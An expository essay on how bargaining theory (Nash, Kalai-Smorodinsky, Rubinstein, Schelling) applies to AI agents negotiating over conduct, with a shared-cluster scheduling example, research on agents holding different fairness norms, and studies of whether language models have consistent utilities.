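# Bargaining Among AI Agents Over Behaviour, Norms and Policies

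## Bargaining over conduct instead of prices

Parties bargain when they could all gain from an agreement but want different ones. The textbook case is a sale. If the owner of a used car would accept as little as $6,000 and a buyer would pay up to $8,000, any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, but the owner loses every dollar the buyer saves. Economists and mathematicians have worked on a formal theory of bargaining since 1950. The theory also covers treaties, wage contracts, lawsuits and quarrels between neighbours over noise.

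It also covers AI agents, which are programs that act on behalf of a person or organisation, called the agent's principal. Today these programs are mostly built on large language models. Agents with different principals already deal with one another. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, count more than 150 organisations that have adopted Agent2Agent, a standard that Google announced in 2025 for delegation and negotiation between agents. The standard specifies how agents exchange messages, but has no provisions on whether the resulting deals are efficient or fair.

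Some of those deals concern money, while others concern conduct, such as which agent may change a shared file, whose jobs run first, and what each will refrain from doing. The economist Thomas Schelling used "bargaining" broadly enough to cover both. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that "most conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations", because what one side can get depends heavily on what the other side chooses to do. The parties may make explicit offers or manoeuvre in silence, as an army does when it occupies or leaves a hill. A strike counts as bargaining, and so does a threat to strike that succeeds without one. A 2026 post, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, applies this broad sense to advanced AI systems and lists what they might bargain over: the allocation of computing power, legal settlements, compensation for an AI's labour, and the document that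 sets out how a jointly trained successor should behave.

### The parts of a bargaining problem

Suppose two organisations share a computing cluster. One is a research institute whose simulations run for days and lose work whenever another job interrupts them. The other is a retailer whose customers send short requests in bursts and give up if they don't get an answer within seconds. Each has put an AI agent in charge of its jobs, and the two agents must agree on the scheduling rules: whose jobs go first, when one job may interrupt another, and what happens to an agent that breaks the rules.

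The mathematician John Nash founded the modern theory of bargaining by reducing disputes like this one to a few elements. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) starts with two parties, the set of agreements open to them, and what each gets if they fail to agree, now called the disagreement point. It then represents each outcome as a pair of numbers, one for each party's utility. A party's utility is higher for outcomes it prefers, and the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so if u describes a party's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a.

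Suppose the cluster's day has ten blocks of time and the rules give one side priority in each block. A block is worth 1 to the institute and 0.5 to the retailer, whose customers' requests can fill at most eight blocks. Write x for the institute's payoff and y for the retailer's. Every division that wastes no block satisfies x + 2y = 10, with y no higher than 4. If the agents reach no agreement, both flood the queue, the cluster spends its day switching between jobs, and each side gets 0, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

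An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could benefit one party without harming another. Giving the institute six blocks and the retailer four, for payoffs of (6, 2), is Pareto-optimal. Giving the institute five and the retailer four is not, because the institute could use the idle block without harming the retailer. A Nash equilibrium, by contrast, is a combination of strategies from which no party can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual flooding may well be an equilibrium, since if the retailer's agent floods the queue, the institute's agent gains nothing by holding back, and vice versa. Two agents can therefore each respond sensibly to the other and still end up in a conflict that leaves both worse off than some agreement they could have reached.

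A bargaining problem is a situation with several possible agreements that all parties prefer to no agreement but rank differently. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the principals have conflicting preferences. An agreement needs everyone's consent, so any single party can bring about disagreement, as Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*.

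Nash made the simplifying assumption that neither party could affect the other's welfare without consent, so failure to agree simply meant no trade. That assumption fails on a shared cluster, where the institute's agent can hurt the retailer by submitting a thousand jobs. How well each side does without an agreement therefore depends on how both agents behave when there isn't one.

### Acts, rules, policies and goals

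Agents can agree about conduct at several levels. The narrowest agreement covers a single act, such as an institute's agent pausing one simulation for a night so that a retailer can get through a holiday sale. Both sides can see within minutes whether the simulation has been paused.

A standing rule covers every case of a certain kind. For example, jobs shorter than a minute might always go ahead of jobs longer than an hour. Such a rule becomes a norm when the group also has a way of responding to violations. Stastny and colleagues formally define a norm in terms of policies that comply with it, a test for whether someone has deviated, and "punishment" policies that agents follow once the test detects a deviation. On the cluster, the test might use a log of how long each job ran, and the punishment might be a week without priority for an agent that labelled its long jobs as short.

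A policy is an agent's full plan of behaviour. Formally, it is a function that takes everything the agent has observed so far and returns its next action, or a probability for each possible action. Two agents can follow the same rule and still have very different policies, because most situations fall outside the rule. The job-length rule doesn't cover what to do during a power cut, or when a third organisation offers to buy the retailer's unused blocks. An agreement on whole policies would settle those cases in advance.

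The broadest kind of agreement is on a goal. The institute and the retailer could replace both agents with one scheduler and agree on its goal, for instance a weighted total of simulations finished and customers served. A goal applies even in situations that nobody foresaw, which creates its own difficulties for parties who want different things from a joint successor.

The broader an agreement is, the more future disputes it would prevent, but the harder it is to verify. The retailer's agent can check a single act by observing it, and a rule by keeping records. To check a policy, it would have to inspect the other agent's program or see how that program responds to every situation that might arise. To check a goal, it would have to know why the program acts as it does.

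### What a price does

Nash's worked example illustrates how much difference money makes in bargaining. Two men, Bill and Jack, have nine household objects between them and no cash. Nash assigns each object a utility for each man; a pen that Jack owns, for instance, is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5.

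Unlike the other items in that list, the ball loses value when it moves, because Bill values it at 2 and Jack at only 1. Bill gives it up anyway because he gains much more than Jack from the other swaps and has nothing more suitable to offer in return. If the men can use money, and the utilities are read as sums of money, the ball stays with Bill, the remaining swaps create a total gain of 18, and a payment of 5 from Bill to Jack leaves each man 9 better off. Money lets the parties first make the total gain as large as possible and then divide it, whereas without money the way they divide the gain affects its size.

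Disputes over conduct often leave less room to adjust than Bill and Jack had with their nine objects. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, warned that economic examples mislead on this point because they mostly involve things people can divide and efforts people can pay for. In his first example, a drainage ditch costs $1,000 and is worth $800 to each of two neighbours, and one expects them to split the bill. In his second, a scout troop needs a scoutmaster for 10 hours a week and is worth 8 hours of each neighbour's time. The arithmetic is the same, but one man has to do the whole job, and Schelling thought it "far from certain" that the other would compensate him with cash or gardening. The cluster presents the same problem, because somebody must hold the administrator's key and it can't be divided.

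Even where payment would solve the problem, it may be unavailable. Schelling notes that a payment between firms could serve as evidence of illegal collusion, that shareholders might misunderstand it, or that the two sides may not trust each other enough. An AI agent may simply have no authority from its principal to spend money. The institute's agent, for example, might know exactly what an uninterrupted night is worth but have no budget to pay for one.

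Without prices, the agents also lack a common unit for comparing gains. When two people haggle over a car, both measure their gains in dollars, so their gains can be compared. But the institute counts simulations and the retailer counts customers. Converting these to utilities doesn't make them comparable, because the unit of each party's utility scale is arbitrary. Whether the institute gains more than the retailer loses has no definite answer until someone chooses an exchange rate between the two scales, and that rate is something else the agents can disagree about.

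A sale is over when the goods and money have changed hands, but a scheduling rule has to hold even on later days when one side would do better by breaking it. The agents must therefore agree on monitoring and on responses to cheating as well as on the rule. A less generous rule that lasts can be better than a generous one that one side will abandon in a month.

A deal can also harm people outside it. Suppose a university group uses the cluster but has no agent at the table. The institute and the retailer could both gain by pushing the university's jobs into the small hours, and in a two-party theory that counts as an improvement, because "Pareto-optimal" means optimal only for the parties counted. Nash's framework leaves out the harm to the university because it considers only the bargainers' payoffs. Kıbrıs notes that critics have long objected to this feature, which economists call welfarism.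 It means that two negotiations with the same payoffs get the same solution, however different they are physically. Price agreements can hurt outsiders too, as when a cartel overcharges its customers, but the risk is broader with conduct because the terms dictate how to behave in a place that other people use.

### Coins, turns and bundles

Parties without money have found partial replacements for it, the simplest being a lottery. In an example from Kıbrıs, a couple who cannot agree between the park and the cinema can toss a coin, which gives each of them an expected payoff halfway between their payoffs from the two outings. Lotteries let the theory treat the set of feasible payoffs as convex (without gaps or dents) even when the options themselves cannot be divided. Nash explicitly allowed for a "fair bargain" in which only one party gains in the end, provided that chance decided which.

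Lotteries work best when the parties' positions mirror each other. Suppose the two agents must install the same scheduling program or nothing will run. One program gives the institute a payoff of 3 and the retailer 2, and the other reverses these payoffs. If they choose by tossing a fair coin that both can see, each has an expected payoff of 2.5. Stastny and colleagues observe that in a symmetric case like this, every way of scoring outcomes that ignores which party is which favours the coin. But the loser has to honour the result, and an agent that agreed to a fair toss has good reason to reopen the matter once it has lost.

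Taking turns applies the same idea over time. Blocks can't be split, but the retailer can average 4.44 a day with four blocks on five days and five blocks on another four. Neither side then takes a large loss on any one day, and each keeps something to withhold if the other cheats. The drawback is that whoever takes the later turn bears the risk that the other operator leaves the cluster first.

The agents can also trade one issue against another, which legislators call logrolling. Suppose a ban on interrupting long jobs would raise the institute's payoff by 5 and lower the retailer's by 2, while a reserve of idle machines for sudden bursts would raise the retailer's payoff by 4 and lower the institute's by 1. The retailer would veto the ban on its own, and the institute would veto the reserve. Together, the two measures raise the institute's payoff by 4 and the retailer's by 2, so both agents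 can sign.

Bundling does not always create value. Schelling describes two projects that each cost 3 and are worth 2 to A and 4 to B. If the projects are handled separately, B carries out both, because neither is worth doing for A alone. B nets 2 and A gains 4. If B can tie the projects together and credibly threaten to drop both unless A does one, A gives in, and B nets 5 while A nets 1. The same projects get built, but linkage has moved 3 from A to B. Linkage can also make extortion possible. In Schelling's example, two sides are negotiating over tariffs on cheese and cars, and one threatens a purely punitive tariff on something else. The threat works only if the agenda allows that other tariff to be discussed. An agent with authority to discuss only the queue is harder to compensate, but also harder to blackmail.

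### Four rules for choosing an agreement

Coin tosses, turn-taking and bundling enlarge the set of possible agreements but do not select one. A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one feasible agreement for every bargaining problem. Some theorists offer such rules as predictions of what rational parties will do, and others as advice to an arbitrator. Kıbrıs distinguishes these two interpretations and attributes the predictive one to Nash.

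Let d₁ and d₂ be what the institute and the retailer get without a deal. Four rules dominate the literature.

- The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, (x − d₁)(y − d₂).
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for. With a₁ and a₂ for the highest payoff each could get from an agreement that the other would still accept, it is the best point at which (x − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (y − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂).
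- The egalitarian solution makes the gains equal, x − d₁ = y − d₂, and as large as possible.
- The utilitarian solution maximises the sum x + y and takes no account of the disagreement point.

On the cluster, both disagreement payoffs are 0, and x = 10 − 2y when no block is wasted. The Nash product is therefore (10 − 2y)y, which peaks at y = 2.5 and gives (5, 2.5), or five blocks each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides payoffs in proportion to the highest each side could get, 10 and 4, so x = 2.5y. Then 4.5y = 10, which gives about (5.56, 2.22). Equal gains mean 3y = 10, or about (3.33, 3.33), which gives the retailer two thirds of the day. The utilitarian rule maximises x + y, which equals 10 − y and is largest when y is 0. It therefore gives the institute every block, for (10, 0), and leaves the retailer no better off than in a permanent fight.

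These four respectable rules, applied to the same small problem with no hidden information, give the retailer payoffs ranging from 0 to 3.33. Small changes to the problem show how the rules differ. The table lists every result in the original units.

| Solution | Cluster as described | Retailer's utilities multiplied by 3 | Retailer could fill all ten blocks | Retailer gets 2 without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
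| Nash | (5, 2.5) | (5, 2.5) | (5, 2.5) | (3, 3.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (5.56, 2.22) | (5.56, 2.22) | (5, 2.5) | (3.6, 3.2) |
| Egalitarian | (3.33, 3.33) | (6, 2) | (3.33, 3.33) | (2, 4) |
| Utilitarian | (10, 0) | (2, 4) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |

Multiplying the retailer's utilities by 3 doesn't change the preferences they describe. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky results stay the same, a property called scale invariance. The egalitarian result changes, and the utilitarian result moves from one end of the range to the other. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules need the parties' utilities to be in a common unit, which disputes over conduct tend to lack.

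Nash derived his rule from four axioms, or required properties. Two are scale invariance and Pareto-optimality. The third, symmetry, requires equal payoffs whenever the two parties' positions are interchangeable. The fourth, contraction independence, requires that the chosen agreement remain the choice if other options disappear. Nash proved that only his product rule meets all four, and the cluster example illustrates the proof. Dividing the institute's payoffs by 5 and the retailer's by 2.5, as scale invariance permits, turns the line x + 2y = 10 into u + v = 2. If the retailer could fill all ten blocks, the two positions would be interchangeable, and symmetry and Pareto-optimality would leave only u = v = 1, which is (5, 2.5) in the old units. The retailer's real limit of eight blocks removes some agreements but not that one, so by contraction independence it remains the choice.

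Not everyone accepts that last step. The limit of eight blocks lowers the best result the retailer could hope for, and arguably this should count. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) showed that a different set of four axioms also singles out a unique solution. It replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that you not end up worse off when the options expand but the other party's best possible result stays the same. Nash's rule can violate this. If the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1), the rule selects (0.75, 0.75). If the set is enlarged so that its corners are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.7) and (0, 1), the rule selects (1, 0.7), so the second party loses 0.05 because the options expanded.

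The egalitarian rule satisfies a still stronger condition, that neither party ever loses when more options become available. But it has to treat the two parties' utilities as comparable, and it is sometimes wasteful. If the retailer could get 3 without a deal, the rule would choose (1, 4), although (2, 4) would be better for the institute and no worse for the retailer. The utilitarian rule is Pareto-optimal and satisfies contraction independence, but it can choose an agreement that one party would rather refuse, as the last column of the table shows. The usual solution is to consider only agreements that both sides would accept, which gives (6, 2) in that case.

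For agents bargaining over conduct, the scale-invariant rules seem the safer starting point because they depend less on information that nobody has. They still require some judgement. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules differ on whether payoffs that the agents cannot all get at once should influence the outcome, and agents built around different principles can each regard their own demand as the fair one.

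The last column also explains much of ordinary bargaining behaviour. When the retailer finds another supplier that would give it a payoff of 2, its share under Nash's solution rises from 2.5 to 3.5, even though the arguments about fairness are unchanged. An agent therefore has reason to improve its own fallback and to worsen the other side's.

### Offers and counter-offers

The axioms describe the outcome of bargaining but not the process. The economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled the process in 1982. Two players divide one unit of something, such as a day of cluster time. One player proposes a division. If the second player accepts, the bargaining ends. Otherwise, a period passes and the second player makes a proposal. Each period of delay multiplies the value of a share by δ, a number between 0 and 1.

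Suppose the proposer can expect a share v. The responder could refuse and become the proposer next period, which is worth δv today. The proposer therefore offers exactly δv and keeps the rest, so v = 1 − δv, and v = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9 the proposer gets about 53 per cent. As δ approaches 1 and delay matters less, the shares approach one half each. Kıbrıs recounts the general result, which Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky proved in 1986. As the players become more patient, the outcome of alternating offers converges to the Nash solution. Two quite different approaches thus give the same result, which is the main reason to take Nash's rule seriously as a forecast.

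Unequal patience changes the shares, and it matters more than who proposes first. If the institute's factor is 0.9 and the retailer's is 0.8, because angry customers make each day of argument more expensive for the retailer, the institute gets about 71 per cent when it proposes first and about 64 per cent when the retailer does.

Schelling, writing a quarter of a century earlier, had doubted that logic alone could settle such a dispute. He argued that at any point within the range of mutually acceptable agreements, at least one party would retreat if pressed, and both know it, so "there is no resting place." He expected the parties' tactics to decide the matter, above all their ability to bind themselves to a demand. Rubinstein's answer is that the losses from delay create a resting place, but only if the thing at stake divides smoothly, both sides know each other's patience, and neither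 can lock itself into a position.

### What a language model's utility could be

All of this depends on utilities, which Nash derived from assumptions about how a party chooses. He assumed that the party can compare any two prospects, that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and that it treats gambles consistently. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) turns axioms of this kind into tests for language models. An agent that fails them has no utility function in Nash's sense, so the product of gains is undefined.

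The evidence on whether models choose consistently is mixed. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or lives saved in different countries. They fitted a utility ranking to each model's choices in each of four domains, and the rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, which suggests something like a utility function. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that fitting a function to a fixed list of statements is too easy a test. It instead tests models on ladders, which are series of outcomes that differ only by degree. A model with coherent values should choose each higher step more often than the one below it when both are compared with the same alternatives. The results from 100 ladders cast doubt on whether the models have coherent values at all.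 *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) finds that most choices fit a single ranking, but that no model chose transitively in all 12 sets of moral dilemmas, which varied in severity and order of presentation.

A model may also rank outcomes without caring about them. Zhou and Ackerman gave models writing tasks in which the best piece would win funding for some outcome. Judges who did not know the condition preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one in 51.2 per cent of decided comparisons, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the model to do well produced the preferred piece 76.8 per cent of the time. Writing essays is very different from bargaining, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about expecting a model to change its conduct when offered something it "prefers".

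Perhaps the relevant utility belongs to the principal, and the model only reports it. This suits the cluster, where the agents serve the real interests of the institute and the retailer. The difficulty is then reporting that utility accurately. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and the other asked what price change would make the person indifferent between two offers. If the person would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both cost $200, consistent answers would have the second become $50 cheaper before the person is indifferent. The models' answers showed large and persistent mismatches, especially between the two kinds of question,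 and averaging over repeated calls does not remove mismatches of that sort.

The wording of a question can change the deal a bargaining agent gets. If one wording puts the retailer's payoff without a deal at 0 and another puts it at 2, Nash's solution moves from (5, 2.5) to (3, 3.5), a difference of two blocks a day for the retailer.

A principal can also write the utility into the agent's instructions. Albayaydh and Zhao put each agent's private valuations in its system prompt, the text an operator gives a model before it starts work, and ran an auction in which honest bidding is the best strategy. One model bid its exact valuation in all 30 trials, while the other did so in 3.3 per cent of them but usually came close. With both models, the item went to the bidder who valued it most. A utility written in a prompt therefore predicts behaviour fairly well, though how well depends on the model.

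People who write an agent's prompt may also misstate their preferences, because they know the agent will use them to bargain. In Kıbrıs's example of a tariff negotiation, two risk-neutral parties settle on a rate of one half under Nash's rule. If the party that wants a high tariff is instead risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the rate, the rate drops to one third. When the rule relies on the preferences that the parties declare, each does best to declare as little risk aversion as it can. A retailer that writes its agent's preferences in a text file can do this in a minute, and so can the institute. Both agents may then be more willing to take risks than either of the organisations they represent.

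The theory can still be useful for language-model agents. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* drops the assumption that agents maximise expected utility, but still describes bargaining in terms of demands, offers, and what each side does if talks fail. That seems sensible. Payoffs can represent the principals' interests as well as anyone can state them, with the agent as an imperfect instrument for pursuing them.

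Under Nash's axioms the parties leave no gain unclaimed, and in Rubinstein's model the other side accepts the first offer. The theory therefore predicts that parties will never fight if they know each other's interests, can divide what is at stake and cannot bind themselves in advance. When agents do fight, one of those conditions has failed. Breakdowns should be most common where the disputed act is indivisible, the agents have no authority to pay each other, and only one issue is open. They should become rarer once the agents may toss a coin, take turns or add a second issue.

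## When agents hold different standards of fairness

Bargaining theory's prediction that well-informed parties will agree assumes that both are looking for the same agreement. In the shared cluster case, four respectable rules gave the retailer amounts ranging from 0 to 3.33. If the institute builds one of these rules into its agent and the retailer builds in another, both agents can know every payoff and want to agree but still press for different deals.

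Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where agents differ over which principle should select among mutually beneficial agreements. It can easily arise when principals train their agents separately and the agents first meet after deployment. The researchers represent each principle as a welfare function, which turns a pair of payoffs into a single score. The utilitarian function adds the payoffs, the Nash function multiplies them, and the egalitarian function takes the smaller one.

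Some demands can't be justified by any reasonable welfare function. Such a function has to be impartial, meaning that the score stays the same if the parties swap payoffs, and its best outcome has to be Pareto-optimal. Suppose the possible agreements are worth (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second party gets one more point from (1, 11), but no impartial function would choose that agreement, so a party that holds out for it is being greedy. Normative disagreement is harder to deal with because each side has a defensible case.

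### Where the disagreement can arise

In the earlier scheduling example, the two agents need to install the same program, either Batch, which is built for long jobs, or Burst, which is built for short ones. If each agent gets a payoff of 1 whichever program they both install, this is a pure coordination game. The agents might still install different programs, for instance because a message got lost, but neither has any reason to hold out for one of them, so they don't need a principle of fairness.

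If Batch is worth (3, 2) and Burst (2, 3), the two sides' interests conflict, but a fair coin settles the choice, as before, provided both agents see the same toss. Without a shared coin, there is only one equilibrium that treats the agents alike, and in it each installs its own favourite with probability 3/5. The programs then match 48 per cent of the time and each side expects 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other side's favourite.

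The trouble starts when the positions are lopsided. In the researchers' main example, Batch is worth (4, 1) and Burst is worth (2, 2).

- The utilitarian function favours Batch, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2.
- The egalitarian function favours Burst, because the worse-off side gets 2 instead of 1.
- The Nash function favours tossing a fair coin. The expected payoffs are (3, 1.5), whose product is 4.5, while each program alone gives a product of 4.

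A utilitarian agent therefore installs Batch, an egalitarian agent installs Burst, and both principals get nothing. Letting the agents toss a coin wouldn't help. The utilitarian agent would reject the toss because it lowers the total payoff from 5 to 4.5, and the egalitarian agent would reject it because it lowers the smaller payoff from 2 to 1.5.

Selfishness doesn't cause this failure. Suppose the institute's agent is the egalitarian and the retailer's agent is the utilitarian. The institute's agent now installs Burst, which is worse for its own principal by 2, and the retailer's agent installs Batch, which is worse for its own principal by 1. Nothing runs, even though both agents are being generous.

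### What happened when separately trained agents met

In 2021 Stastny and colleagues tested the idea on small neural networks that learned by trial and error in four environments. Two were social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. A player scores 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The players cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour.

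The remaining two environments were asymmetric bargaining problems. One was the game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), played repeatedly. The other was a new version of the Coin Game. In it, both players must step on a "cooperation" coin together to collect it, while a "disagreement" coin goes to one player alone. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total but favours one player. A more equal arrangement lets the other player sometimes take a disagreement coin without retaliation.

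The researchers used two learning algorithms. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, has no explicit standard of fairness. Each agent adjusts its policy to raise its own reward, accounting for how the adjustment will change what the other agent learns next. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat uses a chosen welfare function as its explicit standard, which in this case was either utilitarian or inequity-averse. The inequity-averse function is the total reward minus a penalty that grows with the gap between the two players' recent earnings. The algorithm trains a cooperative policy that maximises the welfare function and a punishment policy that minimises the other player's reward. The agent cooperates until it detects a departure from the cooperative policy, and then punishes for a while.

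The key comparison is between self-play, in which agents that learned together play each other, and cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs meet for the first time. To avoid favouring one norm, the researchers scored each outcome under every welfare function in the experiment, as a fraction of the best possible improvement over disagreement, and kept the highest fraction. In the scheduling game, Batch scores 1 because it achieves the full improvement under the utilitarian function. Burst achieves only 4/5 under that function but 1 under the inequity-averse one, so it also scores 1. A mismatch scores 0. A low score therefore means that the outcome fell well short of the best possible under every welfare function tested.

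Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the two social dilemmas. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than in self-play if they had the same welfare function and much worse if they had different ones. In the new Coin Game, a pair of utilitarian tit-for-tat agents from separate runs scored 0.82, and a pair of inequity-averse ones scored 0.95. A pair with a utilitarian first player and an inequity-averse second player scored 0.12, but a pair with those roles swapped scored 0.92.

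That gap probably comes from which player the joint coin favours. If the disadvantaged player is inequity-averse, it takes a disagreement coin as compensation, and the utilitarian agent treats this as defection and punishes it. The researchers observed such punishment. A disadvantaged utilitarian never takes compensation, so there is nothing to punish. Different norms therefore cause conflict only when they require incompatible actions from the players who hold them.

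The evidence is stronger for tit-for-tat than for LOLA. In the new Coin Game, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian policies, so agents labelled as having different norms hardly differed and lost little by being paired with each other. The researchers also discarded some training runs, including those in which a utilitarian agent had learned the egalitarian outcome. Every agent knew the other's rewards exactly, which real agents rarely do. The experiments show that a difference in norms is enough to ruin cooperation, but they don't measure how often this would happen outside a toy environment.

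### Checking for another norm before punishing

When an agent punishes another for holding a different standard of fairness, as if that were cheating, their disagreement escalates into conflict. Stastny and colleagues therefore proposed norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms depending on what the agent has observed. Their version of tit-for-tat gives the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one.

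1. The agent picks a welfare function from its set, at random or in order of preference, and plays the matching cooperative policy.
2. When the other agent does something unexpected, the agent checks whether that behaviour fits a different welfare function.
3. If it does, the agent draws again from its own set and carries on without punishing.
4. If the behaviour looks like plain defection, the agent punishes as before.

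Suppose both agents in the scheduling game accept the utilitarian and the egalitarian function, and in each round each agent picks one of the two with equal probability. They have an even chance of matching in each round, so on average they lose one round before they settle. The program they settle on is random, and over many pairs of agents the payoffs average roughly (3, 1.5), the same as with the coin.

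In the repeated scheduling game, coordination failed only if the two agents' sets shared no function. In the new Coin Game, the pair that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when only the inequity-averse player became flexible, and 0.91 when either the utilitarian player alone or both players did. One flexible agent can thus recover most of the value without the other's cooperation.

Flexible agents can still disagree about how to settle their differences. After a mismatch, one might pick a new norm at random while another waits for its counterpart to switch. The paper's definition allows for norms about choosing norms, but agents built separately may not share those either.

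### What flexibility costs

An agent that accepts either norm is easy to exploit, because when it meets an agent that accepts only one, it will end up following that one. The table gives the payoffs in the scheduling game when the two principals choose their agents' sets of acceptable norms in advance, without seeing each other's choice. It ignores the rounds lost while the agents settle on a norm.

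| | Retailer's agent accepts both norms | Retailer's agent accepts only the egalitarian norm |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's agent accepts both norms | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
| Institute's agent accepts only the utilitarian norm | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |

If the retailer's agent is flexible, the institute does best with a rigid one, because it gets 4 instead of 3. Likewise, if the institute's agent is flexible, the retailer does best with a rigid one, because it gets 2 instead of 1.5. If both principals follow this reasoning, nothing runs. The game has one equilibrium in which both principals choose at random. Each picks the rigid agent with probability 1/3, so both agents are rigid in one case out of nine. A principal that can show its agent is rigid before the other chooses does better than in this equilibrium, which makes locked-in demands a tempting tactic.

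Even a better algorithm could be both unexploitable and easy to get along with only up to a point. Suppose the retailer's agent plays its part of the egalitarian equilibrium. By the definition of an equilibrium, the institute's best reply earns it 2, so no other policy can earn it more, including its part of the utilitarian equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the retailer can't get more than 1 against an institute that plays its part of the utilitarian equilibrium. If each agent sticks to the norm that favours it, the institute can therefore get at most 2 and the retailer at most 1, and they need some way of coordinating to get even that.

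Without such a mechanism, agents may do much worse. Stastny and colleagues prove that in a class of repeated games, some policies that are optimal under their own norms punish each other forever when they meet, because each treats the other's conduct as a violation. A policy that does better than the (2, 1) limit against such opponents can't be part of an equilibrium, so some opponent can exploit it, and this creates a trade-off between exploitability and robust cooperation.

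### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

In *Ultimatum Game*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) described a compromise between always giving in and never giving in. In the game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. By the usual reasoning, the responder should accept even $1, since $1 is better than nothing. But a proposer who can predict that the responder will accept $1 will offer only $1.

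If an agent refuses everything below an equal split, both sides can end up with nothing over a one-cent disagreement, as when one thinks $5 is fair and the other thinks $4.99 is. Yudkowsky suggested accepting low offers with a probability that leaves the proposer no better off than if it had made a fair one. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is a fair split of $10. If the proposer asks for $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer's expected payoff is then just under $5 (6 × 5/6), and the responder's is about $3.33 (4 × 5/6). If the proposer asks for $8, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/8 and expects about $1.25.

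A proposer with a slightly different idea of fairness thus loses only a little, and a proposer gains nothing by exaggerating its claim. *Probabilistic Negotiation* stresses the rule's leniency, since an unequal offer could be an honest mistake. But if the proposer offers a 6:4 split, the two sides together expect only 8.33 of the 10, so the result isn't Pareto-optimal. Yudkowsky accepted this loss deliberately, because Stuart Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining solution can always be Pareto-optimal and also give agents no reason to lie about their utilities.

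People refuse low offers more often than the rule requires. In one set of results that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted $4 in 79 per cent of cases and $3 in 45 per cent, so a proposer could expect $4.74 from keeping $6 and only $3.15 from keeping $7. Refusing more often may make sense when responders differ. Suppose most accept $3 with 70 per cent probability, which gives the proposer an expected $4.90, but some accept it with 90 per cent probability, which gives $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is of the second kind, a proposer can expect more from offering everyone $3 than from offering $5. The other responders would have to refuse $3 more often to remove that advantage.

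The same rule works in the scheduling game. A retailer's agent that considers (2, 2) fair would accept Batch with a probability just under 1/2. The institute then expects just under 2 from insisting on Batch, which is no better than accepting Burst. The retailer expects about 0.5. That's a poor result, but both sides do better than if neither ever gave way.

An earlier post by Yudkowsky, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, gives the underlying principle that an agent should accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. Suppose (12, 12) is fair and a complete failure to cooperate gives (8, 8). The agent should refuse (11, 13), because that deal would reward the other side for its self-serving idea of fairness. The agent can accept (10, 11), because the other side would have done better by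 agreeing to (12, 12). *Cooperative Oracles* later formalised this by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes that the player doesn't regard as exploitation.

In the comments on the post, Armstrong proposed reducing the waste by giving each party what the other thinks it deserves. In the scheduling game, the retailer thinks the institute deserves 2 and the institute thinks the retailer deserves 1. The result is (2, 1), which is exactly the limit for agents that stick to equilibrium policies. Another commenter objected that an agent's own payoff would then no longer depend on how generous its standard was, so the slightest spite or error could lead it to claim that the other side deserves less. A small penalty for greedy standards, as in Yudkowsky's version, gives the agent a reason to be fair.

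None of these rules defines fairness. The post assumes a "magical" definition and covers how to act on it. The acceptance rule depends on the proposer knowing the probabilities in advance and on the responder actually walking away when the random draw calls for refusal. A refusal must also cause the proposer a loss that it can't recover by trying again. Otherwise, an offer with a 5/6 chance of acceptance each time will soon succeed.

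### Do language models already share a norm?

The agents in the 2021 experiments disagreed because the researchers gave them different welfare functions. Large language models, by contrast, learn from much the same text, so they might pick up the same idea of fairness. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites a finding that fairness in language-model bargaining comes from pretraining, the initial phase, when a model learns from a huge body of text. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites another finding, that negotiating agents with similar training can converge on correlated strategies.

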